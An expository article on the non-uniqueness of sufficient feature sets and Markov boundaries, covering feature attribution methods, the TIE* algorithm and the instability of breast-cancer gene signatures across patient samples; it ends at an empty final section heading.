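# Non-uniqueness of sufficient feature sets and the reliability of attribution methods

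## What it means for a feature to predict, to be used and to cause

A classifier is a rule, usually a computer program, that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam or tumours into high and low risk. It works from features, which are measured inputs such as the activity of a gene, the brightness of a pixel or a passage of text. A set of features is sufficient if it holds all the information that the data offer about the outcome. Often several such sets exist. When features are correlated, meaning that one carries information about another, one can stand in for the other, and different small sets can classify equally well. Finding one set therefore does not show that it is the only one or that its features cause the outcome. The best-documented case comes from breast-cancer research, where gene signatures (lists of genes whose activity together predicts how a patient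 will fare) derived from different groups of patients barely overlapped but predicted about equally well.

The same ambiguity applies to trained models. A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs match the known outcomes in a set of examples. Inspecting these numbers rarely reveals why the network gave a particular answer, so researchers use attribution methods, which score each input's importance to the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the task as dividing the credit for a single prediction among its features. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method relies on assumptions about how to do this. For instance, a method may have to define what it means for a feature to be absent, or choose a reference input to compare with. They also warn that most attribution scores measure associations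 relative to a chosen reference and should not be read as causal effects.

### Three questions about one barometer

Suppose a house has two barometers, one in the hall and one in the kitchen, and its owner writes a program to forecast storms. The program receives both readings, but its rule is to announce a storm whenever the hall reading falls below a certain level.

Both barometer readings predict storms about equally well, but the program uses only the hall reading. Neither barometer causes the storm; a drop in air pressure moves both needles and also brings the bad weather. Which features predict storms is a fact about the data, which ones the program uses is a fact about the model, and what causes storms is a fact about the world.

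Philosophers have long used the barometer to distinguish causes from mere signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an experimenter could set the dial with a randomising device, independently of the air pressure. The correlation between dial and storm would then vanish, whereas it would survive if the dial were a cause. Papineau (1978) contrasts the barometer with condensation. The fall in pressure also makes water vapour condense, which is a step on the way to rain, but rain would have followed even if the barometer had not fallen. In past weather records, the barometer reading and condensation could still predict rain equally well.

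Causal language is also appropriate for the question about the model, which is one reason people confuse it with the question about the world. Typing a false hall reading into the program changes the forecast but not the weather. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the true features of an object from the values that someone feeds into the algorithm. Those values cause the algorithm's output whatever the causal relations outside the computer, even where the outcome causes the feature, as a disease causes its symptoms.

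"Predicts" can also mean two things. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) separates the information a feature gives on its own from the information it adds once other features are known. A doctor may want to know which biomarkers go with a disease, or whether a particular test is still worth ordering when the other results are in. A feature can be informative in either sense without being informative in the other. If x1 equals the outcome and x2 is a slightly noisy copy of x1, then x2 predicts well alone but adds nothing to x1, much like the kitchen barometer. If instead x1 and x2 are independent coin tosses and the outcome is 1 exactly when they differ, neither toss alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. According to Ewald and colleagues, no single importance score can reveal both kinds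 of association.

Whether an analyst should explain the data or the model depends on the task. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of a popular attribution score, one that breaks the correlations between inputs and one that preserves them. They trained a model to predict default from loan records, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The ranking from the correlation-breaking score lowered the predicted risk far more, so that score is more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the model's prediction. The correlation-preserving score can give credit to an input that the model never receives. In a health survey of 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of five-year mortality, and the score still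 rated it as important because it correlated with features the model did use.

For gene research the preference reversed. Chen and colleagues took activity measurements for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The correlation-preserving ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist drawing up a shortlist would probably want informative genes to share the credit, even if a particular model did not use some of them. But the example moves from the question about the data, which genes are informative, to the question about the world, which genes cause the response. The ranking places causal genes beside genes that merely correlate with them, and Chen and colleagues could count how many causal genes it recovered only because they had chosen the causes themselves.

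Feature importance can also be measured for a training procedure, rather than for the data or a single model. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance, distinguish three targets: one fitted model, the models that a given procedure tends to produce from samples of a given size, and the best possible predictor for the population. A feature may matter in most models that the procedure produces but not in the one that a hospital has installed. Burk and colleagues note that none of these targets yields a causal effect on the outcome.

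### Sufficient for the data, sufficient for the model

The definition of a sufficient feature set can be made exact. Write Y for the outcome and S for a set of features, and let

R(S) = E[(Y − E[Y | S])²],

which is the smallest average squared error that any rule could achieve with S alone, given unlimited data. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, count S as sufficient when R(S) equals the error achievable with all the features. A lemma in *MinShap* (2026) gives an equivalent condition for predictors that output full probabilities and earn their best score by reporting the true ones: S does as well as all the features exactly when, once the values in S are known, the remaining features carry no further information about Y. In general this second condition is the stricter one, since a feature could affect how widely Y scatters without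 moving its average. For a yes-or-no outcome the two coincide, because the average of Y is then simply the probability of a yes.

Neither definition involves a model, so sufficiency in this sense is a property of the data. As Wan and colleagues point out, the full set of features is always sufficient. Sufficiency therefore singles out interesting features only if the set must also be minimal, meaning that nothing can be removed from it without losing sufficiency.

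A minimal sufficient set is not always the smallest one. In the example of the two coin tosses, the outcome is 1 when they differ. If a third feature copies the outcome, that feature alone is sufficient, so the smallest set has one member. The pair of tosses is also minimal, because either toss alone gives no information about the outcome. Even the smallest set may not be unique. *Theoretical Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information* (2016) includes a case with five features in which V1 with V2 and V1 with V3 are equally small and equally informative. Wan and colleagues prove that the minimal set is unique under assumptions that include, roughly, that every combination of feature values can occur. The proof does not apply when features are so strongly correlated that some combinations cannot occur.

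*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "sufficient input subset" for a part of one particular input that is enough for a given model to keep its decision. Suppose the model decides in favour of a class whenever its output reaches a threshold. To test a subset, Carter and colleagues leave it unchanged, replace the rest of the input with a mask (usually the average value of each feature) and check whether the output still reaches the threshold. In a beer review, a few words about vanilla and bourbon might be enough for a model to predict a high rating for aroma.

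Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use a stricter version of sufficiency, which requires the decision to stay the same whatever values the other features take. Their example also shows that a minimal sufficient subset inside a model need not be the smallest. Let the output be 1 if x1 is 1, or if x2 and x3 are both 1, and consider the input (1,1,1). Fixing x1 guarantees the output, so {x1} is the smallest sufficient subset. Fixing both x2 and x3 also guarantees it, but fixing only one of them does not, so {x2, x3} is minimal but not smallest.

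A feature set can be sufficient for the data even if the model ignores it, as with the kitchen barometer. Conversely, a badly trained classifier may base a diagnosis on a mark on the X-ray film that has nothing to do with the disease. The mark is then a sufficient input subset for that decision, but not for the data.

### Five models that no test on the data can tell apart

We can represent the barometers with two binary features. Let x1 be 1 when the hall reading is low and 0 otherwise, and let x2 be the same for the kitchen. The two are always equal in the data, with half the cases at (0,0) and half at (1,1). The outcome is 1 (a storm) when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Janzing and colleagues use the same input distribution in one of their examples.

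{x1} and {x2} are both minimal sufficient feature sets, and no useful set is smaller. The pair {x1, x2} is also sufficient, but not minimal. We consider five models. The first outputs x1, the second x2, the third the average of the two values, the fourth the larger value and the fifth the smaller.

| | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
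| Outcome | 0 | never observed | never observed | 1 |
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| average | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| max(x1, x2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(x1, x2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five models are perfectly accurate because they differ only at (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur. Accuracy is an average over cases in the data, so it doesn't depend on the middle columns and cannot show which input a model uses. More data from the same source would not help. If outputs must be 0 or 1, the only perfectly accurate models are x1, x2, max and min, but if intermediate outputs are allowed, there are infinitely many.

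The difference matters in practice when the hall barometer's needle sticks. If a storm is coming and only the kitchen barometer falls, the program receives (0,1). The x2 and max models correctly predict a storm, the x1 and min models wrongly predict none, and the average model outputs one half.

A model uses an input if changing that input, alone or together with others, changes the output, and the change to that input makes a difference of its own. Changing one input at a time is not enough to test this. At (1,1), the max model still outputs 1 if only x1 or only x2 drops to 0, but it depends on both, since its output drops to 0 when they drop together. Changing inputs together can also change the output when the model uses only one of them. Resetting x1 and x2 together changes the output of the x1 model, but that model does not use x2, because changing x2 has no effect when x1 is held at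 either value.

This definition is incomplete unless it specifies which inputs the test may include. If all four are allowed, the x1 model uses x1, the x2 model uses x2, and the other three models use both. If only (0,0) and (1,1) are allowed, x1 never changes without x2, so the test can't distinguish using x1 from using x2. It can show only that the output depends on the pair.

Researchers disagree about which range of input settings to consider. Janzing and colleagues call x2 obviously irrelevant to a model that outputs x1, which means they count settings that never occur in the data. The Dummy axiom, which Chen and colleagues take from Sundararajan and Najmi, also counts such settings, because it requires a feature to score zero if changing it leaves the output the same for every setting of the other features. Critics reply that many of these settings are impossible, and that a model's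 response to an impossible patient is of little interest. This objection is stronger for a negative age, which no patient has, than for a wrong barometer reading, since barometers do break. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) use a narrower range for a different purpose. They study how the model's output behaves as one feature moves within a chosen distance of its present value. For example, a loan applicant whose credit score can rise by at most 20 points before the deadline has no use for knowing what a 300-point rise would do.

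Whether a feature affects a model's output can depend on the range of inputs considered, as an example from Ewald and colleagues shows. Two features, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data and unrelated to the outcome, and the model outputs x1 − x2. On the data its output is always 0, so neither feature makes any difference to it. Shuffling the values of x1 among the cases, so that they no longer match x2, raises the model's average squared error from 1 to 3.

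## How different feature sets can carry the same information

The two barometers are interchangeable because their readings always agree. Features can also replace one another even when they often disagree, and two features together can sometimes replace one. Conditional independence covers all these cases.

Write T, for "target", for the outcome. A feature A is independent of T given B if, among cases with the same value of B, knowing A does not change the probabilities for T. In the definition that Peters uses in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014), this means that

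P(T, A | B) = P(T | B) · P(A | B)

for every value of B that can occur. It follows that P(T | A, B) = P(T | B) for every combination of A and B that can occur. The shorthand is T ⊥ A | B. A storm is independent of the kitchen barometer given the hall barometer, because someone who has read the one in the hall learns nothing more in the kitchen.

### Markov boundaries

Let F be the set of all features. A subset M is a Markov blanket of T if

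T ⊥ (F \ M) | M,

where F \ M stands for the features outside M. A Markov blanket is thus a sufficient feature set, in the stricter sense that concerns the full probabilities of the outcome. A Markov boundary is a minimal one, so no smaller part of it is a blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined both terms in 1988.

Data are faithful to a diagram of causes and effects if the only independences in the data are those that the diagram's arrows imply. One can then read the boundary off the diagram. According to Peña, Nilsson and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries*, it consists of T's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. To see why the other causes belong there, suppose that a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Once the alarm has sounded, learning that there was an earthquake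 makes a burglary less likely, so the earthquake is informative about the burglary without causing it.

*Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) applies these concepts to gene signatures. A signature is maximally predictive if no classifier using any of the measured genes predicts the outcome T better, and non-redundant if removing any of its genes would make prediction worse. The paper proves that the signatures with both properties are exactly the Markov boundaries of T. A disease therefore has more than one best signature exactly when T has more than one Markov boundary.

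The result requires a score that rewards correct probabilities, which accuracy does not do. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* (Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, 2021) gives the example of a feature X that is 1 in half of all cases. The outcome is positive with probability 0.9 when X is 1 and 0.6 when X is 0. The best guess is "positive" in both cases, and it is right 75% of the time overall. A classifier that ignores X is therefore as accurate as one that uses it, even though X is informative and belongs in the boundary.

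Two sets can also predict equally well while carrying different information. If T is the sum of two independent quantities with the same spread, each predicts T as well as the other, but the Markov boundary of T contains both. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos therefore recommend a stricter test for anyone who wants to learn about the subject matter rather than just make predictions. Two sets X and Y are information equivalent if T ⊥ X | Y and T ⊥ Y | X, meaning that neither adds information about T once the other is known. This test needs much more data than a comparison of accuracy because it requires fitting a model to both sets at once. With few cases, it may wrongly count different sets as equivalent.

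### When there is only one boundary

Let A, B and C be sets of features with no members in common. The data have the intersection property if

T ⊥ A | B ∪ C and T ⊥ B | A ∪ C together imply T ⊥ A ∪ B | C.

In words, suppose we already know C. If A adds nothing once we know B, and B adds nothing once we know A, then A and B together add nothing. This fails for the barometers, because each reading adds nothing once we know the other, yet the pair predicts the storm perfectly.

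Peña and colleagues cite a theorem that the intersection property guarantees a unique boundary. To prove it, suppose there are two boundaries, and let C be the features they share, A the features found only in the first, and B the features found only in the second. Since A ∪ C is a blanket, B adds nothing to A ∪ C. Likewise, A adds nothing to B ∪ C. By the intersection property, A and B together add nothing to C, so C is a blanket by itself. Since a boundary contains no smaller blanket, both boundaries must equal C.

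The property always holds if every combination of feature values can occur. Peters found the exact condition for continuous data, and his argument also explains why redundant features cause trouble. He starts from a combination (a, b) that can occur and changes one coordinate at a time, moving only to combinations that can also occur. If neither A nor B adds information about T once the other is known, none of these moves changes the prediction for T. The prediction is therefore the same for every combination the moves can reach. If they can reach every possible combination, A and B are uninformative about T. With the barometers, moving from (0,0) to (1,1) would require passing through (0,1) or (1,0), which never occur, so the prediction can differ between the two observed combinations.

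Peters also constructs a case with continuous measurements. A lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B equals A plus an error of at most 0.3. The outcome is close to 10 if B is positive and close to 0 if B is negative. The error is too small to give B a different sign from A, so {A} and {B} are both boundaries. The same data could arise if A caused B and B caused the outcome, or if A caused both directly. Peters knew of no method that could recover the right diagram from such observations alone.

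### The example of genes A, B and C

Statnikov and Aliferis illustrate the consequences with three genes. Gene A influences both the outcome T and gene B, and T in turn influences gene C:

B ← A → T → C

The example specifies which combinations of values can occur but not their probabilities, so it covers a whole class of cases. In a simplified version with a yes-or-no outcome, gene A's activity is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. If A is 2, B is also 2; otherwise, a coin toss sets B to 0 or 1. The patient has the disease (T = 1) with probability 0.9 if A is 2 and 0.2 otherwise. C is 0 or 1 and matches T in 80% of patients. The probability of disease is then as follows.

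| | C = 0 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 2 (and so B = 2) | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| A is 0 or 1 (and so B is 0 or 1) | 0.06 | 0.50 |

A doctor can find the right row by checking either whether A is 2 or whether B is 2, but needs C to find the right column. All four probabilities differ, so the doctor needs both the row and the column. {A, C} and {B, C} are therefore both Markov boundaries, and no classifier can outperform the best one built on either set.

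The probabilities in the table describe the whole population, so the ambiguity would remain with infinitely many patients. It also doesn't require a dense network, since no variable in the diagram has more than one direct cause or more than two direct effects. The genes A and B are far from identical, and share only the part of their information that matters for T. They agree in only two-thirds of patients, with a correlation of 0.75, and a doctor who knows that A is 0 cannot tell whether B is 0 or 1.

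The sets differ in causal meaning. A is a direct cause of T and C is a direct effect, so {A, C} contains variables directly linked to the disease in the diagram. B is associated with T only because A influences both, so a drug that changed B would not help the patient. A researcher whose software returned only {B, C} would have a good diagnostic test but would study the wrong gene, B.

Testing features one by one does not find a sufficient set here. A common test is whether a feature still adds information when all the others are known. C passes, but A and B both fail because each makes the other unnecessary. Discarding every feature that fails would lose the information about the row of the table. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos call a feature indispensable if it belongs to every solution, like C, and replaceable if it belongs to some but not all, like A and B. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the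 Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, use the one-by-one test to check for uniqueness. The features that pass are exactly those that all boundaries share, and the boundary is unique if and only if these features form a boundary by themselves. Here only C passes, and {C} is not a boundary, so the boundary is not unique.

### How the number of sets grows

Suppose that T depends on k separate quantities, and that for each quantity there are m features, any one of which carries all its information about T. A minimal sufficient set then takes one feature from each group. There are m choices for each of the k groups, so the number of sets is

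m × m × … × m = m^k.

If 50 features form 10 groups of 5 interchangeable features, and a minimal sufficient set takes one feature from each group, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 such sets. Two sets picked at random share 2 of their 10 features on average, and about 11% of pairs share none. Gene lists could therefore barely overlap even if every list were optimal, although chance differences between small groups of patients can also cause this.

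A single feature can also be interchangeable with a combination of others. In an example from *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020), A carries the same information about the target T as C, and B carries the same information as D and E together. F has no substitute. The boundaries are {A, B, F}, {C, B, F}, {A, D, E, F} and {C, D, E, F}, so they differ in size as well as content. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos define a solution as a set of the smallest possible size, so they would count only {A, B, F} and {C, B, F}.

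Peña and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a station transmits a number from 0 to 3 through two relays. One relay's message indicates only whether the number is in {0, 1} or {2, 3}, and the other's indicates only whether it is in {0, 2} or {1, 3}. The receiver combines the two messages. If there is no noise and all four numbers are equally likely, the receiver's number alone is a boundary, and so is the pair of relays. With any noise, the pair of relays is the only boundary.

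### Finding all the boundaries with TIE*

Most feature selection methods return one set without indicating that others exist. Statnikov and Aliferis designed an algorithm called TIE* (for "target information equivalence") to find them all.

1. Run a base algorithm that finds one Markov boundary, M, in the full data.
2. Output M.
3. Choose a set of features, G, to remove from the data.
4. Run the base algorithm on the remaining features to obtain a new set.
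5. If the new set predicts T as well as M does, output it as another boundary. Return to step 3 until there are no more sets G to try.

In the three-gene example, suppose the base algorithm first returns {A, C}. When TIE* removes A, the base algorithm returns {B, C}, which predicts equally well, so it is a second boundary. Removing C leaves {A} or {B}, which predicts less well, so TIE* rejects it. Removing both A and B leaves {C}, which TIE* rejects for the same reason.

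An older method, iterative removal, deletes every gene in one signature before searching for the next, so it can never find two signatures that share a gene. After it found {A, C}, for example, only B would be left. Another common method, resampling, repeats the selection on random samples of the patients. Statnikov and Aliferis point out that because resampling relies on chance variation between samples, it may stop producing different signatures once the dataset is large, even where several are equally good.

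The first test of TIE* used artificial data that had exactly 72 optimal signatures. TIE* recovered all 72, both with 30 variables and with 1,000. Iterative removal found only one, because all the others shared a variable with it. KIAMB, a randomised algorithm by Peña and colleagues, found none. KIAMB can in theory discover every boundary if the data meet certain conditions, but only after infinitely many runs. It also needs a great deal of data.

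Statnikov and Aliferis next used resimulated data, generated by a network model that imitates real gene-expression measurements, and varied the sample size from 300 to 30,000. The number of maximally predictive signatures fell at first, but from 4,500 samples onwards it stayed between 160 and 644. They concluded that small samples explain part of the multiplicity and that the relations among the genes and the outcome explain the rest. These counts probably overstate the number of true boundaries. Only 53 to 279 of the signatures contained no smaller signature from the same output, which suggests that many of the others included unnecessary genes.

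The tests on real patients used six pairs of cancer datasets. Signatures were found in one dataset of each pair and tested in the other, which came from a different laboratory or a different type of gene chip. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. TIE* reached the best average AUC of any method tested in 5 of the 6 validation datasets, while each of the eight other methods did so in at most 2. In the remaining dataset, on subtypes of lung cancer, TIE* fell short by less than 0.009. On average, its signatures also performed as well in the new data as the original data had suggested, while those of the other methods lost 0.02 to 0.03. These results support the claim that many different signatures can predict well, but they do not show that the signatures carry identical information. The signatures for each dataset also had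 many genes in common.

TIE* is guaranteed to find every boundary only if the sample is large, the base algorithm suits the data, and the comparison in step 5 gives the right answer. For the gene data, Statnikov and Aliferis used a base algorithm called HITON-PC, partly because of its record on such data. HITON-PC looks for the direct causes and effects of T, so it can miss the other causes of those effects, which also belong to the boundary. Peña and colleagues had shown that its original version also sometimes returns a more remote effect by mistake.

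Interpreting the results causally requires further assumptions. *Causal graph-based analysis of genome-wide association data in rheumatoid arthritis*, which applied TIE* to genetic variants, lists four. If they hold, every variant in the boundaries is either in the disease's immediate surroundings in the causal diagram or statistically equivalent to variants that are. Gene B would count as equivalent, so TIE* does not identify the causes even under these assumptions.

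Speed is another limitation, because the number of boundaries can grow exponentially with the number of genes, so no algorithm can list them all quickly in every case. TIE* finished within several hours on each of the six microarray datasets, which Statnikov and Aliferis took as a sign that real data are far from the worst case. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) later expanded TIE* into a family of algorithms and compared it with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 datasets. The method of Borboudakis and Tsamardinos has similar guarantees and was often orders of magnitude faster. It adds one feature at a time, as many standard methods do, but goes back to try the alternatives at each step.

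*GEMSS* (Henclová and Šmídl, 2026) is a more recent method that does not aim for a complete list. It fits a statistical model in which every small feature set that explains the data well forms a peak of probability. Several components of the model search for peaks at the same time, with a penalty if two settle on the same one. In tests with 100 cases, 200 features and three equally predictive sets of ten, GEMSS scored 0.84 to 0.91 for recovering the right features, where 1 is perfect. The next best method scored 0.69 to 0.75. The comparison did not include TIE*.

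Henclová and Šmídl also used GEMSS on measurements of small molecules from patients. It found eight feature sets for diabetes, with an average F1 score of 0.94, and eight for preterm birth, with an average of 0.85. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. In both datasets, two sets shared on average little more than a quarter of their combined features. But neither dataset had more than 149 cases, and similar F1 scores fall far short of showing that the sets carry the same information. The sets are best seen as candidates for an expert to examine.

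### Exact and approximate equivalence

Researchers disagree about how often real data have more than one exact boundary. Statnikov and colleagues describe such data as common in practice. Bhaduri, Ma and Janson (2025), in *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses*, argue that interesting cases should be "vanishingly rare" for proportions that sum to 1, such as the shares of different microbes in the gut. Suppose there are four proportions, and T equals X1 + X2 plus noise. Since X1 + X2 = 1 − X3 − X4, both {X1, X2} and {X3, X4} are boundaries. But if T depends on X1 + 0.999·X2 instead, {X3, X4} is no longer one. (Any three of the four proportions determine the last, which can create further boundaries of three features, but Bhaduri and colleagues set these aside as trivial.)

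The three-gene example is just as sensitive to small changes. If the probability of disease were 0.20 when A is 0 and 0.21 when A is 1, {A, C} would be the only boundary. Small measurement errors also leave only one boundary, and which one can depend on which gene the laboratory measures better. Wang and Wang prove that adding a little random noise to every feature outside a chosen boundary makes that boundary unique. If the laboratory replaces 1% of the readings of B with random values, {A, C} is the only boundary. If the errors are in the readings of A instead, the only boundary is {B, C}, which leaves out the gene that causes the disease.

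Wang and Wang use this instability to prove an impossibility result about measures of how strongly one variable causes another. One might want such a measure to be computable from the distribution of the data and to change only slightly when that distribution does. If the boundary is unique, one might also want the measure to be zero for a feature outside it and, for a feature inside it, at least as large as the information that feature adds. No measure can meet all these conditions for a feature that belongs to some boundaries but not others, because one tiny change to the data can leave the feature inside the only boundary and another can leave it outside.

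Some cases are less fragile. In Peters's example with continuous measurements, both boundaries still work despite small errors because the two clusters of values are far apart. Something similar could happen if a disease had two sharply distinct subtypes and many genes differed clearly between them.

Approximate equivalence causes much the same difficulty when data are limited. If 1% of A's readings are replaced at random, the probability of disease for a patient with a reading of 2 falls from 0.9 to about 0.895. In theory this difference makes the boundary unique, but a study of a few hundred patients could not detect it. Some of the hundreds of signatures that TIE* still found in large resimulated samples may likewise differ by amounts too small to detect with 30,000 samples.

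Even when a task has only one boundary, many other feature sets may be useful. Wan and colleagues generated 3,450 artificial prediction tasks, each with a single known boundary. Training on the boundary alone lowered the median error by 2% to 35% compared with training on all the features, depending on the type of model. Many other sets also did better than the full set. In a simple linear model, each unnecessary feature adds only about σ²/n to the expected squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of cases. Omitting a feature that belongs to the boundary adds an error that does not shrink as n grows. A set that contains the boundary and a few extra features can therefore predict almost as well as the boundary itself.

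## Why gene signatures change with the patients sampled

Some outcomes would have several equally good feature sets even if data were unlimited. Gene researchers also usually measure thousands of genes in a few hundred patients at most, so chance differences between groups of patients affect which genes seem to predict the outcome best. As a result, two laboratories can publish different gene lists even if they study the same disease in the same way.

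### Choosing 70 genes out of 25,000

A gene is active, or "expressed", when a cell copies it into RNA, usually as a step towards making a protein. A microarray, a small chip covered with spots of DNA, measures this activity for thousands of genes at once. Each spot binds genetic material from one gene, so the amount that sticks indicates how active that gene was. A study of tumours produces a table with a row for each patient, a column for each gene and a final column for the patient's outcome.

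Breast cancer was an early application because doctors could not tell in advance which patients would do well without chemotherapy. Weitzman (2002) reported on a study in which Laura van 't Veer and colleagues measured 25,000 genes in about 100 breast tumours. They wanted to predict which patients would soon develop distant metastases, which are tumours that have spread to other organs. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, describe how they chose the genes:

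1. Pick 78 patients at random as a training set, and record whether each stayed free of distant metastases for more than five years.
2. For each gene, calculate the correlation between its activity and this outcome.
3. Rank the genes by the strength of the correlation, whether positive or negative.
4. Build a classifier from the top 70 genes.
5. Test the classifier on 19 other patients.

According to *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics* (Abraham, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2010), the classifier used a simple method: it compared a new tumour with the average profile of each outcome group and chose the group whose profile correlated more closely with the tumour's.

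The signature also predicted survival in a larger group of 295 patients. *A gene expression signature as a predictor of survival in breast cancer* (van de Vijver, He and colleagues, 2002) assigned 180 of them to the poor-prognosis group and 115 to the good-prognosis group. Ten-year survival was 54.6% in the poor-prognosis group and 94.5% in the good-prognosis group.

Other laboratories also found signatures that predicted survival, but with different genes. A longer list of 231 genes from van 't Veer's study shared only 17 with another laboratory's list of 456. Later signatures also had little overlap. *Multiple signatures of a disease in potential biomarker space* (Ow and Kuznetsov, 2015) cites a collection of 42 breast-cancer signatures that together contained 3,427 genes, only 15 of which appeared in ten or more signatures.

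### Eight separate lists from one group of patients

The laboratories had used different chips, statistical methods and patients, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Ein-Dor and colleagues removed all three differences by repeatedly applying van 't Veer's method to the data it was developed on. They used 96 patients and the 5,852 genes whose activity varied substantially between tumours.

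They first counted the genes related to the outcome. For each gene, they shuffled the outcomes among the patients 100,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data gave a correlation as strong as the real one. In total, 1,234 genes passed a threshold that allows about 10% of the selected genes to be false positives. So more than 1,000 genes probably carried some information about the outcome, and a list of 70 had to leave most of them out.

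Next, they ranked the genes using 77 of the original 78 training patients, excluding one with too many missing values. They built one classifier from the top 70 genes, another from genes 71 to 140, and so on down the ranking, so no two classifiers shared a gene. Seven of the lower groups, including genes 701 to 770, predicted the outcome as well as the top 70 did.

A test on 19 patients is a weak basis for calling classifiers equal, since a single error changes the error rate by five percentage points. Ein-Dor and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with 1,000 random divisions of the patients into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In more than 70% of the divisions, at least one lower-ranked group of genes made no more errors than the top 70 in both training and testing. The average number of such groups was about four. When the researchers shuffled the patients' outcomes, the classifiers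 made about 9.5 errors in 19 test cases, as expected by chance, regardless of the genes' ranks. The success of the low-ranked genes was therefore not an artefact of the method. However, all 1,000 divisions reused the same 96 patients, so the test did not measure how the lists would perform on other patients.

Other researchers had suggested that the 70 genes predicted outcome only because they reflected whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, proteins through which the hormone oestrogen can stimulate growth. Tumours with these receptors tend to have better outcomes. Ein-Dor and colleagues created a version of the data in which receptor status and outcome were uncorrelated, and all eight classifiers still predicted outcome.

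They also measured how much the top 70 changed from one group of patients to another. Any two groups of 77 drawn from the 96 patients had at least 58 patients in common, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. They then imitated independent groups by bootstrapping, which draws patients with replacement, so one patient can appear several times and another not at all. The average overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Two lists of 70 picked at random would share about 70 × 70 / 5,852 = 0.8 genes if drawn from 5,852 genes, and about four if drawn from the 1,234 outcome-related genes. The rankings therefore contained real information, but not enough to determine which genes belonged at the top.

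Even 12.2 is probably too high for independent patients. Bootstrapping draws repeatedly from the same 96 patients, so a gene that correlated with the outcome in them by luck tends to do so again in each draw. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, found less overlap in a larger dataset. Kim pooled eight studies with a total of 1,372 patients, drew groups of 100 and listed the top 100 genes for each. On average, two lists shared 1.33% of their genes. However, Kim ranked the genes with a different statistic, and the pooled patients were more varied than van 't Veer's.

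Ein-Dor and colleagues recommended that when an analysis involves an arbitrary choice, such as how to divide the patients, researchers repeat the analysis with many alternatives and report the range of results. This can also reveal inflated accuracy claims. *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same Biological Processes?* reports that when data from many published studies were divided repeatedly, the published success rates were unlikely to occur in a typical division.

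### How chance reorders the genes

Ein-Dor and colleagues identified three properties of the data that together make the list unstable:

- Many genes are correlated with survival.
- The differences between their correlations are small.
- Each correlation varies considerably from one group of patients to another.

With 77 patients, they estimated that a gene's measured correlation typically varies by about 0.1, while the leading genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. Even a gene ranked around 1,000th could enter the top 70 in another sample. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, treat this as a problem for any ranking based on noisy scores.

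A short calculation shows how easily two genes can change places. The standard error of a correlation r measured in n patients, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is approximately

(1 − r²) / √n.

Suppose one gene has a true correlation of 0.40 with the outcome and another has 0.35. With 77 patients, the standard errors are 0.84/8.77 = 0.096 and 0.8775/8.77 = 0.100, close to the 0.1 that Ein-Dor and colleagues found. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

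√(0.096² + 0.100²) = 0.138.

The true difference of 0.05 is only 0.36 times this standard error, so if the estimated difference is normally distributed, the weaker gene will rank above the stronger one about 36% of the time.

To cut this probability to 5%, the true difference must be 1.645 times its standard error. This requires

n = (0.84² + 0.8775²) × (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,600 patients.

If the two genes are correlated, the errors are not independent, because an unusual group of patients tends to push both correlations in the same direction. If the genes have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the probability of a swap with 77 patients falls to about 31%, and around 900 patients are enough to reduce it to 5%.

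A stable list needs more patients than this, because it depends on many comparisons and some genes near the cut-off will be almost tied. The number of patients required grows with the inverse square of the difference between two genes' correlations. Separating genes with correlations of 0.40 and 0.39 equally reliably would take about 39,000 patients if the errors are independent.

### How many patients a stable list needs

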